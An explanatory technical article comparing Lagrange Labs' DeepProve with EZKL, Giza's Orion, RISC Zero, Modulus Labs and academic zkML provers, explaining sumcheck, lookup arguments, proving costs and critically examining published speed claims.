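# Lagrange Labs' DeepProve compared with EZKL, Modulus Labs, Giza, RISC Zero and academic systems for proving AI inference

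## What a proof of AI inference shows and how it is made

Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) is a branch of cryptography that lets the operator of an AI model prove what the model computed while keeping chosen information secret, usually the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Much of the interest in zkML comes from hosted models. A customer of a hosted language model receives only text and cannot tell from it whether the advertised model wrote it.

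*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an operator can cheat to save money: running a smaller model when demand is high, storing weights at lower precision than advertised, skipping layers, shortening the context, using a cheaper hidden prompt, reducing reasoning, or reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. If the operator does this only occasionally, users can't detect it from the visible text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that routing services may secretly swap in another model to cut costs, and attackers may tamper with the text on its way to the user.

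DeepProve is software that addresses this problem with a cryptographic proof. Its maker, Lagrange Labs, is a New York company that builds verification tools for AI and cryptocurrency and reports having raised $21.5 million from investors including Founders Fund and 1kx. The company launched DeepProve in March 2025 (Lagrange Labs, *Lagrange's DeepProve*, 2025). It says the first proof of a full language model followed in August 2025 and that it released the code in June 2026 (Lagrange Labs, 2026). The model was OpenAI's small GPT-2, according to Lagrange Labs' *engineering updates*.

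### The statement and its limits

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim behind such a proof as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the set of weights and F is the exact computation that the model performs. For models that pick their words partly at random, r is a random seed, which the server must not choose. A model that always picks the most likely next word needs no seed, so the claim is y = F(W, x).

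The customer never needs to see W, but holds a commitment to it, a short fingerprint that the operator published beforehand and that binds the operator to one exact set of weights. The full claim is that the operator knows weights matching this fingerprint, and that running F on those weights and this prompt gives this reply. Lagrange Labs states this as "the output Y came from running the model on input X".

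This is a narrow claim. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, the operator can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that date. A valid proof is also possible with a badly trained W. Song adds that a proof does not guarantee the truth of what outside tools return to the model, and that it shows the operator holds a correct record of the computation but not which chip ran it.

A fingerprint also doesn't identify the model by name. If the weights are open, anyone can compute the fingerprint from the published file and check that it matches. Customers of a closed model can tell that the same committed model answered today as yesterday, but they have to rely on the operator or an auditor to know which model it is.

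Such a proof is still indirectly useful for safety. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an auditor or user checking whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated, or a modified version for which the results no longer hold. All the evidence about safety comes from the evaluation, and the proof only shows that the running model is the one evaluated. In its documentation for *DeepProve*, Lagrange Labs first says that a proof establishes the correct model and the correct computation, then promises that DeepProve will "prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior". That promise does not follow, because a deceptive model that runs exactly as committed passes every check.

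Cryptographers distinguish several properties that people often lump together under the word "proof". Correctness means that an honest prover (the party that runs the model and makes the proof) can convince the verifier (the party that checks it), while a dishonest prover almost always fails. Succinctness means that the proof is small and quick to check compared with the computation. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

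A system such as Sable can be correct and succinct without being zero-knowledge. Sable's proofs reveal values that depend on the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models and trusted auditors. Succinctness is a matter of degree. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model is 134.8 MiB, whereas the academic system zkLLM makes proofs of under 200 kB (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

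### Preparing the model and recording the run

The operator first quantises the model, replacing its floating-point numbers with integers. With a scale of 1/64, for instance, a weight of 0.30 becomes 19, since 19/64 is about 0.297. Proof systems need integers because an exact proof requires a function with one right answer, and floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step in a way that depends on the order of the steps. Solberg points out that results vary with the GPU program and the number of requests in a batch, and that changing one word choice changes every later word.

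The integer model does not always produce the same output as the original. In Sable, it picks the same likeliest next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text set. Scores on ordinary benchmarks change much less. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg measured differences of at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Song points out that an operator who serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one will sometimes find that the two disagree, and then cannot honestly prove the output it served. Even the failure to give a proof leaks a little information about the model's hidden values. Serving the integer model avoids the mismatch but may reduce accuracy.

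The operator next commits to the weights by computing a fingerprint of them. One common method is to build a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes small blocks of the encoded data, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash remains. Changing one weight changes this final hash, which serves as the fingerprint. Other systems compute the fingerprint as a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. With either method, the prover can later "open" the commitment by revealing a requested value with evidence that it agrees with the fingerprint.

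According to Lagrange Labs, a DeepProve operator exports the trained model to ONNX, a standard file format, and supplies sample inputs. The software uses these to quantise the model and generates the keys for proving and verifying. The operator runs this setup once per model.

Then the model runs on the customer's prompt, and the prover records every intermediate value. This record is called the witness. The prover still has to show that the values are consistent with each other, and it uses different methods for the arithmetic and the non-linear steps.

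### Proving the arithmetic: sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums of products. Sumcheck is a protocol for checking such a sum without adding it up. Checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n short rounds of question and answer. *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits the protocol to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

Suppose the prover claims that the four numbers 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. Two binary variables, a and b, are enough to label them: position (0,0) holds 1, (1,0) holds 3, (0,1) holds 4 and (1,1) holds 10. Exactly one polynomial passes through all four values without using a square or higher power of either variable:

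g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab

This is the multilinear extension of the list. It also has values at points that are not in the list, such as (5, 7), and the protocol depends on these extra points. The arithmetic uses a finite field, here the integers modulo 101, where counting starts again from 0 after 100.

In round 1, the prover adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1), keeping a as a variable, and gets 5 + 8a. The verifier evaluates this at a = 0 and a = 1 and adds the results, 5 + 13 = 18, which matches the claimed total. It then picks a random value for a, say 5, and computes 5 + 8·5 = 45. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 45.

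**Round 2.** The prover sends g(5, b) = 11 + 23b. The verifier checks that 11 + 34 = 45 and picks another random number, say 7. The formula gives 172, which is 71 modulo 101. The only remaining claim is that g(5, 7) = 71. The verifier computes g at that point, or has the prover open a commitment there, and finds 71.

If the prover claims a false total of 20, it can't send the correct line, 5 + 8a, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 18. It might send 5 + 10a instead, which passes because 5 + 15 = 20. The two lines meet only at a = 0. At the verifier's random a = 5, the false line gives 55 instead of the true value, 45, so the prover needs a second false line to support the 55. It sends 11 + 33b, which passes because 11 + 44 = 55. At b = 7, this line gives 242, which is 40 modulo 101. But g(5, 7) is 71, so the verifier rejects the claim.

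The cheat works only if a random number falls where a false line crosses the true one, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening per round, or at most 2 in 101 overall. More generally, *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves that an honest prover always passes and that a false total passes with probability at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the size of the field. A lower degree reduces this bound, which is why *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) recommends multilinear polynomials. Real systems also use far bigger fields. Sable draws its sumcheck challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements.

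Matrix multiplication suits this method very well. Multiplying two matrices A and B of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 69 billion multiplications and produces almost 17 million entries. The verifier does not go through the entries. It picks one random point (s, t) and asks for the value there of the multilinear extension of the product C, which is again a single sum:

C(s, t) = Σₖ A(s, k) · B(k, t)

With 4,096 terms, the protocol takes 12 rounds. If any entry of C is wrong, the value at the random point is almost certainly wrong too. Xia and colleagues note that the prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the matrices, so proving the product of large matrices takes far fewer operations than computing it.

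After the last round, the verifier needs one value of A and one value of B. If B contains weights, the prover supplies its value by opening the weight commitment. If A contains the previous layer's output, the claim about A starts a sumcheck on that layer. GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, chains sumchecks in this way from the model's output back to its input. DeepProve builds on sumcheck, while EZKL compiles the model into equations for a general-purpose proof system.

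### Proving the non-linear steps: lookup arguments

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that are not sums of products, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. These functions take many operations to express as field arithmetic, so the prover uses a fixed table of all valid input-output pairs. A lookup argument proves that every pair in the witness appears in the table.

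Here is a table for ReLU on the integers from −4 to 3, with counts for a layer that applies it to −3, 2, 2 and −1.

| Input | Output | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

A widely used method called LogUp turns this into an equation between two sums. The verifier picks random numbers α and β, and each pair becomes a single number, input + β · output. The prover then shows that

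Σ 1/(α − pair used) = Σ (times used)/(α − table row)

where the left side runs over the pairs in the witness and the right side over the rows of the table. Suppose the prover pretends that ReLU(−3) is 3. The left side then contains a fraction for the pair (−3, 3), no row on the right matches it, and the two sides differ for almost every choice of α. Since both sides are sums, GKR can prove them.

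The method can miss a forged pair if the number of times it appears is a multiple of the modulus. Modulo 101, for example, a forged pair that appears 101 times contributes 101/(α − pair), which is zero. Solberg had to deal with this problem because a 16,384-token sequence through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups, while Sable's basic field has only about 2 billion elements. Sable therefore splits the lookups into smaller groups. Table size is another constraint, since each extra bit of input doubles the number of rows. Sable's table has 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million.

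### Checking the proof

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends random numbers during the exchange. In practice, the prover generates them by hashing everything it has sent up to that point, including its commitments, so it cannot choose numbers that would make a false claim pass. This method, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later. The transform does not hide anything by itself. As *VeriLoRA* (2025) notes, plain sumcheck reveals values of the polynomial, so a zero-knowledge system has to mask them.

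A verifier checks a DeepProve proof using the input, the output, a commitment to the model and a verification key. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) reports that this takes 1 to 3.7 seconds for a language model's whole reply. The "milliseconds" figure in Lagrange Labs' press release may hold for small models, but not for these language models.

### Why proving costs far more than running

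The key measure is proving overhead, the resources needed to make a proof divided by those needed to run the model. It varies widely. Xia and colleagues report an overhead of about 1,000 for one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a data-centre GPU. For inference on a single workstation GPU, Solberg reports 41 to 50, measured against an integer version of the model in Sable's own serving engine.

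Proving is slow partly because it uses finite-field arithmetic. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits. Multiplying two of these in 32-bit pieces by the schoolbook method takes 64 small multiplications, plus a reduction modulo a prime. Xia and colleagues add that until very recently provers did not use tensor cores, the GPU units that do most AI computation. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which are much faster, but numbers in them risk wrapping around. For example, 60 + 60 equals 19 modulo 101. A prover could exploit such a false equality unless the system also proves that every number stays within bounds.

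The witness is a bigger burden. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers for the 16,384-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B, nearly twenty for each weight in the model. Training adds to the burden because the witness also includes the gradients, which determine how each weight should change. By Xia and colleagues' figures, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

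The prover then has to commit to all of this data, either by encoding and hashing every number or by multiplying each one into a sum of curve points. In one hash-based scheme that Xia and colleagues cite, committing to and proving a polynomial with 268 million coefficients takes 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU. When the data doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, moving it out and loading it again takes additional time.

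Some of the proving work does not depend on how much text the model handles. When Xia and colleagues measured fine-tuning, the work of opening the weight commitments stayed nearly constant as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values increased. A prover's speed in tokens per second therefore means little unless the sequence length is also given.

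## Sumcheck systems: zkCNN, zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve

DeepProve is one of several provers that apply sumcheck directly to the layers of a neural network. An early one, zkCNN (2021), handles convolutions, in which an image model slides a small grid of weights across a picture and sums the products at each position.

zkCNN also made GKR cheaper for neural networks. In the classical protocol each layer reads only from the layer before it, so the prover has to carry the weights through every layer until the one that needs them. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT* (2025), credit zkCNN and one other work with a version in which any layer can read the committed weights directly. They built zkGPT on zkCNN's code.

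### zkLLM

zkLLM (2024) brought the method to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It proves matrix products with sumcheck and non-linear functions with a lookup argument called tlookup. A separate protocol, zkAttn, covers attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one.

Attention is awkward to prove because it uses softmax, which takes exponentials and scales them to sum to 1. A single table of exponentials covering all 16-bit inputs would need 65,536 rows. According to Qu and colleagues, zkLLM splits numbers into digits instead. Since e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, a prover can look up the two halves of a 16-bit number in tables of 256 rows each and multiply the results.

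zkLLM takes 803 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.39 seconds per token. *DiFR* (2025) reports another 986 seconds for committing to the weights, but an operator does this once and reuses the commitment. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would need about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving, which comes from multiplying both times by 2,000. The 23 days should be 986 seconds, and the 18 days assume a new proof for every token, which DeepProve avoids.

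Xia and colleagues ran the public zkLLM code on a 7-billion-parameter model and timed a single layer at 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes, 1.9 times the published figure for a model nearly twice the size. Their test used synthetic weights, a refactored release of the code and a different version of the A100, so it is not a close replication. They also found that this release still accepts a proof after someone changes only the weights. The release therefore doesn't tie the proof to a particular model, which is the main thing a customer would want from it.

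### zkGPT

zkGPT proves a pass through GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server with a 16-core Xeon processor. The proof is 101 kB and takes 0.35 seconds to check. Without their optimisations, Qu and colleagues needed 52.3 seconds on the same machine with the same 32 threads.

Part of the gain comes from preparing the matrices for sumcheck faster. Quantised weights are small integers, so the prover can compute their possible products in advance and replace most multiplications with additions. It also skips the zeros that pad each matrix to a power of two. On one thread, the time for GPT-2's matrix products fell from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds.

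For division and square roots, the prover supplies the answer and proves that it lies in the right range. To show that z is x/y rounded to the nearest integer, for example, it is enough to show that

(2z − 1) · y ≤ 2x < (2z + 1) · y

For 17/5, the correct answer is 3, and 25 ≤ 34 < 35 holds. A prover who claims 4 would have to show that 35 ≤ 34. This check replaces the hundreds or thousands of equations that earlier systems used for the same division.

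Each rounding step still needs a range check, which is slow to prove, so Qu and colleagues merge neighbouring steps and round only once at the end. In normalisation, which rescales each token's values, the mean, variance and standard deviation then need one rounding check instead of three. Merging cut the time for lookups from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds, but lookups still take more than half of the total proving time.

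The last optimisation lets the processor's threads work in parallel. GKR normally proves one layer at a time, and the threads spend much of their time waiting for each other. Because zkGPT's prover has already committed to the rounded intermediate results, it can check many layers at once. This reduced the time spent on the layer-by-layer sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds.

The 21.8 seconds are for an input of only 32 tokens. The proof also leaves out the conversion of tokens into vectors, and takes the vectors as public input instead. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkAgent* that earlier systems of this kind also leave out the final choice of a token.

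### How DeepProve proves a whole reply

A language model writes one token at a time, but DeepProve waits until the reply is finished and proves one pass over the full sequence. For a 64-token prompt and a 448-token reply, that pass covers 512 token positions. Proving every new token from scratch would require proving a pass over 64 tokens, then one over 65, and so on up to 511, for a total of 128,800 positions, about 250 times as many.

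One pass is enough because of the causal mask, a rule in these models that lets each position use only its own token and earlier ones. The model's prediction after token 100 is therefore the same whether or not the text continues. The prover needs to show that each token in the reply is the one the model predicted as most likely from the tokens before it, so a forged token would fail the check.

Ordinary servers store results for earlier tokens in memory so that they don't have to recompute them. A proof of that procedure would have to show that every value read from memory is the one written there earlier. Gailly and colleagues avoid this extra work because DeepProve certifies the finished text rather than the procedure that produced it.

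DeepProve first runs the quantised model on the sequence and records the witness, a stage called trace generation. The prover then proves the matrix products with the chained sumchecks described above.

Matrix products create larger numbers, which the model has to scale back down and round. DeepProve uses lookups to prove this rounding and the non-linear parts of softmax and normalisation. In the original LogUp lookup method, the prover has to commit to fractions that depend on the verifier's random number α. DeepProve uses LogUp-GKR, which adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and proves each level with a sumcheck. As Solberg explains, this removes every commitment that depends on α.

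*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026), which uses DeepProve in a scheme for rewarding miners who run AI models, identifies DeepProve's commitment method as HyperKZG. HyperKZG is based on elliptic curves and needs public parameters made from a secret number that someone must then destroy. zkGPT uses Hyrax, which needs no such secret.

In Xia and colleagues' GPU tests of DeepProve, rounding and activation lookups, including their sumchecks, took 45% to 63% of the time. Commitments took 18% to 25%, and openings 5% to 9%.

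DeepProve can also divide the work among several machines, because the trace already holds the values that pass between parts of the model. One machine can prove a later part without waiting for another to prove an earlier one. *zkComposer* (2026) applies the same idea to zkGPT. It splits the GPT-2 proof into 12 parts and commits to the values at the boundaries, which adds about 1% to 3% to the total proving time. With a 64-token sequence, the proof was ready up to 4.83 times faster.

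### The published speeds

Gailly and colleagues report peak proving rates of 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. With several machines, the rate rises to 1,855 tokens per minute, which is 10.7 times the single-machine rate if the figure is for GPT-2. Adding machines shortens the wait and reduces the memory each one needs, but it doesn't reduce the total computation a proof requires.

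The single-machine rates come from the faster of two CPU machines, whose processors Xia and colleagues list as an EPYC 9254 and a Ryzen 9. Their conversion to seconds per token implies about 128 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 64 for Gemma 3 on the slower machine.

The code repository that Gailly and colleagues opened in June 2026 lists much lower rates than the paper: 67 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3, on a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory. Hardware explains part of the difference, since the paper's rates also drop on its slower machine. The repository doesn't explain the remaining factor of about two.

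Perhaps the repository's times include trace generation and the paper's do not, or perhaps the two sets of times come from different versions of the software. For a 512-token Gemma 3 sequence, the repository lists a 27 MiB proof, while Xia and colleagues got a 16.7 MB proof from the public code.

According to the repository, GPT-2's outputs with 12-bit numbers have a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to those of the floating-point model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It does not measure how often the chosen token changes, which can happen even when the outputs are very similar if the two leading candidates have almost equal scores.

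### Is DeepProve 20 to 60 times faster?

Gailly and colleagues claim that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. Lagrange Labs (2026) claims "up to 60×" in the press release for the code but 10 to 30 times in the repository, where it lists zkGPT's speed as about 0.05 tokens per second.

That rate assumes each zkGPT proof covers one new token, so one proof every 21.8 seconds gives 2.75 tokens per minute. DeepProve proves 64 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 and 174 for GPT-2, which are 23 and 63 times as high. These ratios roughly match the range in the paper.

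But tokens are counted differently for the two systems. The repository calculates DeepProve's rate by dividing all 512 tokens in the sequence by the proving time. By the same method, zkGPT handles 32 tokens in 21.8 seconds, or about 1.5 per second. DeepProve's best GPT-2 rate is 2.9 per second, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about 2, and DeepProve also ran on newer processors. At the repository's rate for DeepProve, 1.12 tokens per second, zkGPT is slightly ahead.

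Sequence length also affects the time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), an outside study of quantisation that uses DeepProve, measured about 73 seconds for GPT-2 at 4 tokens with 32 CPU threads. Going from 4 to 32 tokens, the length zkGPT used, multiplied the time by about 1.8, which implies roughly 130 seconds. That is six times as long as zkGPT took, though on different hardware. Reducing the weights from 16 to 12 bits made little difference.

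DeepProve's large fixed overhead matters less for longer texts. In Xia and colleagues' GPU tests, a Gemma 3 proof took 270 seconds for 64 tokens and 1,278 seconds for 1,024, so sixteen times as many tokens took less than five times as long.

Proving a long reply would still take much less work with DeepProve than with running zkGPT once per token, mostly because DeepProve makes one proof for the whole sequence. In principle, zkGPT's faster matrix and rounding methods could also be used to prove a whole sequence at once, with added proofs for the token vectors and the choice of each token.

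zkAgent already does this kind of whole-sequence proof. Wang and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, three months before the DeepProve paper, although Lagrange Labs had announced a Gemma 3 proof in September 2025. zkAgent covers the entire path from tokens to the chosen output, and it can attach proofs that a tool, such as a web service, really returned the result that the model used. An example with a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove.

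One version of the zkAgent paper reports 0.40 seconds per token for a 512-token GPT-2 sequence, a 767-fold speed-up over zkGPT. At that rate, zkAgent's single proof for the sequence takes about 205 seconds. The speed-up implies that zkGPT needs 512 proofs of about 307 seconds each. Each zkGPT proof takes only 1.5 times as long as zkAgent's, so most of the speed-up comes from making one proof instead of 512. According to Xia and colleagues, a later version of the paper lowers zkAgent's time to about 0.30 seconds per token. That is slightly faster than DeepProve's best figure of 0.34, but on a different server processor.

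The table counts every token in the sequence, including the prompt.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s | 0.39 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 | 16-core Xeon server | 21.8 s | 0.68 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | Xeon 6982P-C server | About 154 s | 0.30 |
| DeepProve, repository | GPT-2 | 512 | 24-core server | 456 s | 0.89 |
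| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 | 32 | 32 CPU threads | About 130 s | 4.1 |

zkLLM's figure is striking because its model is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Its GPU accounts for some of this. When Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 with an A100, it took 15.8 seconds, compared with 21.8 for zkGPT on a CPU. A comparison with zkGPT alone therefore makes the previous state of the art look slower than it was.

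### An outside test of DeepProve

Xia and colleagues also tried to reproduce DeepProve's published rate. They ran the unmodified code on a CPU with 24 threads, using Gemma 3 and a 512-token input. The median of three runs was 57.1 tokens per minute, 89% of the 64 that Gailly and colleagues report for a 24-core server. This is good agreement, given the difference in hardware.

The figure of 57.1 tokens per minute excludes trace generation. Xia and colleagues report a total time of 1,615 seconds, 67% of it spent generating the trace. Processing 512 tokens in the remaining 533 seconds or so gives about 57 tokens per minute. With the trace included, the rate is only 19 tokens per minute.

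A customer has to wait for both stages to get a proof, so 19 is the more useful number for this machine. The operator has to run the model anyway to produce the reply, but a model this small normally runs in seconds, while DeepProve spent 18 minutes on the trace. Better software could probably remove most of this delay. On an A100 GPU, the trace took 3% to 6% of the total time for inputs of 64 to 1,024 tokens, and DeepProve handled the longest input at about 48 tokens per minute, counting both stages.

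Memory was a harder limit. DeepProve failed on a 40 GB GPU even with Gemma 3, because committing to the model's large vocabulary table needed too much memory. It worked on an 80 GB GPU, but the server's main memory use rose from 60 GB at 64 tokens to 260 GB at 1,024. The one-time setup took another 295 to 460 seconds.

Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration. Some attempts ran out of buffer space, and others hit a bug in how the software works out the dimensions of the data, which also occurred on the CPU. However, the repository lists Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters, among its "confirmed working models". Lagrange Labs' press release from the same month describes Llama-class models as still "in active development", and nikkolasg (2026), in *DeepProve is open source*, wrote that Llama 2 runs "but not optimized".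 The largest model DeepProve proved in these outside tests was GPT-2 Large (about 774 million parameters), with a 16-token context in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*.

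## EZKL, Giza, RISC Zero and Modulus Labs, and the speed claims between them

DeepProve's competitors differ mainly in what they turn a model into before proving it. EZKL turns it into equations written for that one model, while Giza's Orion and RISC Zero turn it into a program for a virtual processor. Suppose a small layer multiplies 2,000 inputs by a matrix of 200,000 weights to get 100 sums, then applies ReLU to each. A sumcheck prover such as DeepProve can check all 100 sums together in 11 rounds.

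### EZKL: a circuit for each model

EZKL, from the company Zkonduit, reads an ONNX file and builds a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. A Halo2 circuit resembles a spreadsheet in which every row has to satisfy fixed equations. One row might hold a weight, an input, a running total and the new total, with the equation

new total = old total + weight · input

The layer needs 200,000 of these products. *Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues, 2025) estimates the layer's Halo2 circuit at about 200,000 gates. Further equations ensure that each input has the same value in all 100 sums that use it.

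The finished sums then go through a lookup table for ReLU. EZKL replaces Halo2's own lookup method with LogUp, according to its *Benchmarking ZKML Frameworks*. The table must cover every value a sum might take, and it occupies rows in the same spreadsheet. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) points out that EZKL can therefore use tables only for small ranges of values.

Before the first proof, EZKL runs the model on sample inputs to choose the number scales and the size of the spreadsheet. It then generates a proving key, which holds the fixed parts of the circuit in the form the prover needs, and a shorter verification key. For a network with two million parameters, Zakharov and colleagues got a proving key of 8.3 GB and a verification key of 4.1 MB. For MobileNetV2, a compact image model, the proving key was 76 GB and the prover needed 204 GB of memory.

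Memory use grows with the circuit because the prover turns each column of the spreadsheet into a polynomial. At 32 bytes per number, a column with two million rows takes 64 MiB, and the prover has to extend the column to several times its length to check the equations.

In *Benchmarking CNN Components in EZKL*, Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues measured proving time and peak memory layer by layer, using EZKL 23.0.3 on a 14-core Intel processor with 125 GB of memory. Making a matrix layer's circuit 50 times larger raised proving time from 1.1 to 16.8 seconds and peak memory from 0.3 to 4.1 GB. A layer that takes the maximum of neighbouring values needed 261 seconds and 52 GB. Convolutions tested on their own ran out of memory, although small image models containing them fitted in under 60 GB.

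Two of their conclusions are doubtful. They call higher precision "free" because proving took the same time at both settings, but EZKL's calibration had produced almost identical circuits, so the test may have compared nearly the same precision twice. They also blame ReLU for one image model's failure, but another of their models uses ReLU and needed only 11 GB. Layers that take a maximum, which the second model lacks, are a more likely cause.

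### Orion and RISC Zero: a program on a provable processor

Giza's Orion also starts from an ONNX file but translates the model into Cairo, a programming language made for proofs. The layer becomes a loop that multiplies, adds and then compares each sum with zero. A virtual processor runs the program and records every step. The prover uses a STARK, a type of proof built on hashing, to show that each step follows from the one before. The proof's equations describe the processor, so they stay the same for every model.

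RISC Zero applies this idea to RISC-V, an instruction set that real processors use. A developer can write the model as an ordinary Rust program. For each product in the layer, the processor loads a weight, loads an input, multiplies, adds, updates a counter and jumps back to the start of the loop. At six instructions per product, the matrix alone takes 1.2 million instructions. The prover has to show, for each instruction, that the processor fetched the right instruction, changed the right register and read the value last written to memory.

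RISC Zero's advantage is that it can prove any program that compiles for its processor, including the code that prepares the model's input or acts on its output. Circuit compilers such as EZKL can handle only operations that their developers have translated into equations.

Giza's commitment to Orion is uncertain. In an unpublished note to its benchmark, EZKL wrote that Giza had begun offering a proving platform that runs EZKL behind the scenes, so Giza may already have been relying on a competitor's prover for part of its business.

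### Jolt Atlas: lookups without the processor

Jolt is a zkVM that proves most processor instructions by looking up their results in tables. Jolt Atlas, from ICME Labs, keeps the lookups but replaces processor instructions with the operations in an ONNX file. It therefore proves the matrix product in the example as one operation, using sumcheck, instead of as 1.2 million instructions.

For ReLU, Jolt Atlas splits each number into pieces, much as zkLLM does for exponentials. Take an 8-bit number such as 37, which is 2 · 16 + 5. The upper half, 2, includes the sign bit. From it, small tables give two values: 32, the upper half's contribution to the result, and 1, which means that the number is not negative. The lower half gives 5, and the result is

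ReLU(37) = 32 + 1 · 5 = 37

For a negative number, both values from the upper half are 0, so the result is 0. The method uses tables of 16 rows instead of one table of 256 rows. It also makes lookups manageable for 64-bit numbers, which would otherwise need an impossibly large table.

For some other functions, such as tanh, Jolt Atlas divides the input by 4 so that a smaller table covers the range. Benno and colleagues consider the error acceptable for most tasks, but it can be large. For example, tanh(1.5) is about 0.91, while tanh(1.5/4) is about 0.36. Because the division changes the model, the proof applies to the altered version, which an operator would have to serve and test for accuracy.

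On a MacBook with an M3 chip and 16 GB of memory, Jolt Atlas proved a language model with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds. Benno and colleagues compare this with 237 seconds in EZKL's published benchmark and claim a 17-fold speed-up. They did not run EZKL on the MacBook, so the ratio also reflects any difference in hardware. EZKL needed another 404 seconds to generate keys, against less than a second for Jolt Atlas. Jolt Atlas proved GPT-2 in 38 seconds, but the paper gives no sequence length, so this time can't be compared with DeepProve's.

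Benno and colleagues also argue that DeepProve is inefficient because general GKR adds overhead to matrix multiplication. That objection applies when a prover represents every multiplication as a gate in a circuit. It applies much less to DeepProve, which runs sumcheck directly on the matrix product.

### Modulus Labs: an early benchmark and Remainder

Modulus Labs compared proof systems for AI before most of these products existed. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) tested Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN on simple networks made of layers like the one above. They measured proving time and memory as the networks became wider and deeper, and concluded that practical uses would need a custom prover.

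The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold proving overhead, doesn't match its own timings. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the paper gives 0.008 seconds for running a small network and 0.6 seconds for proving it with zkCNN's method, a ratio of 75. noze got the same ratio when recalculating it from the paper's cost equations.

The custom prover, Remainder, uses GKR like DeepProve does, but Modulus Labs applied it to decision forests. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, such as whether a customer's income is above a threshold, and a forest combines the results of many trees. Every tree performs the same kind of computation, so GKR can prove many copies of it together.

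In *Scaling Intelligence*, Arsenis, Cao and colleagues (2024) used Remainder to prove inference for 128 trees on 128 inputs in under 54 seconds, or about 0.003 seconds per tree per input. Remainder commits to data with Ligero, a hash-based method that needs no secret setup. Proving took 180 times as long as running the forest on a CPU. For DeepProve, Xia and colleagues list author-reported overheads of 24 to about 1,000 times. These figures can't be used to rank the two provers because the models and baselines differ.

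Both Modulus Labs papers appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive in May 2026, but they are reposts of the 2023 and 2024 originals, so they are not evidence that the company still develops Remainder. Most of the contact addresses are personal emails, which may mean that the team has moved on.

### EZKL against Orion and RISC Zero

EZKL reports that its prover was on average 2.92 times faster than Orion and 65.88 times faster than RISC Zero, and used 64% and 98% less memory, respectively. EZKL's team ran the test, disclosed this and published the code. The models were a linear regression, a support vector machine (a simple classifier), a random forest and another tree ensemble. These were the only types all three tools supported, so the test included no neural network. Orion ran out of memory on the random forest even on a machine with 1,000 GB.

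BrainBench, a comparison site, adapted the same test suite and lists the software versions, though not the hardware. It gives these proving times:

| Model | EZKL 8.1.7 | Orion 0.2.2 | RISC Zero 0.19.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.25 s | 0.71 s | 43 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.12 s | 0.76 s | 174 s |
| Tree ensemble | 0.11 s | 0.99 s | 43 s |

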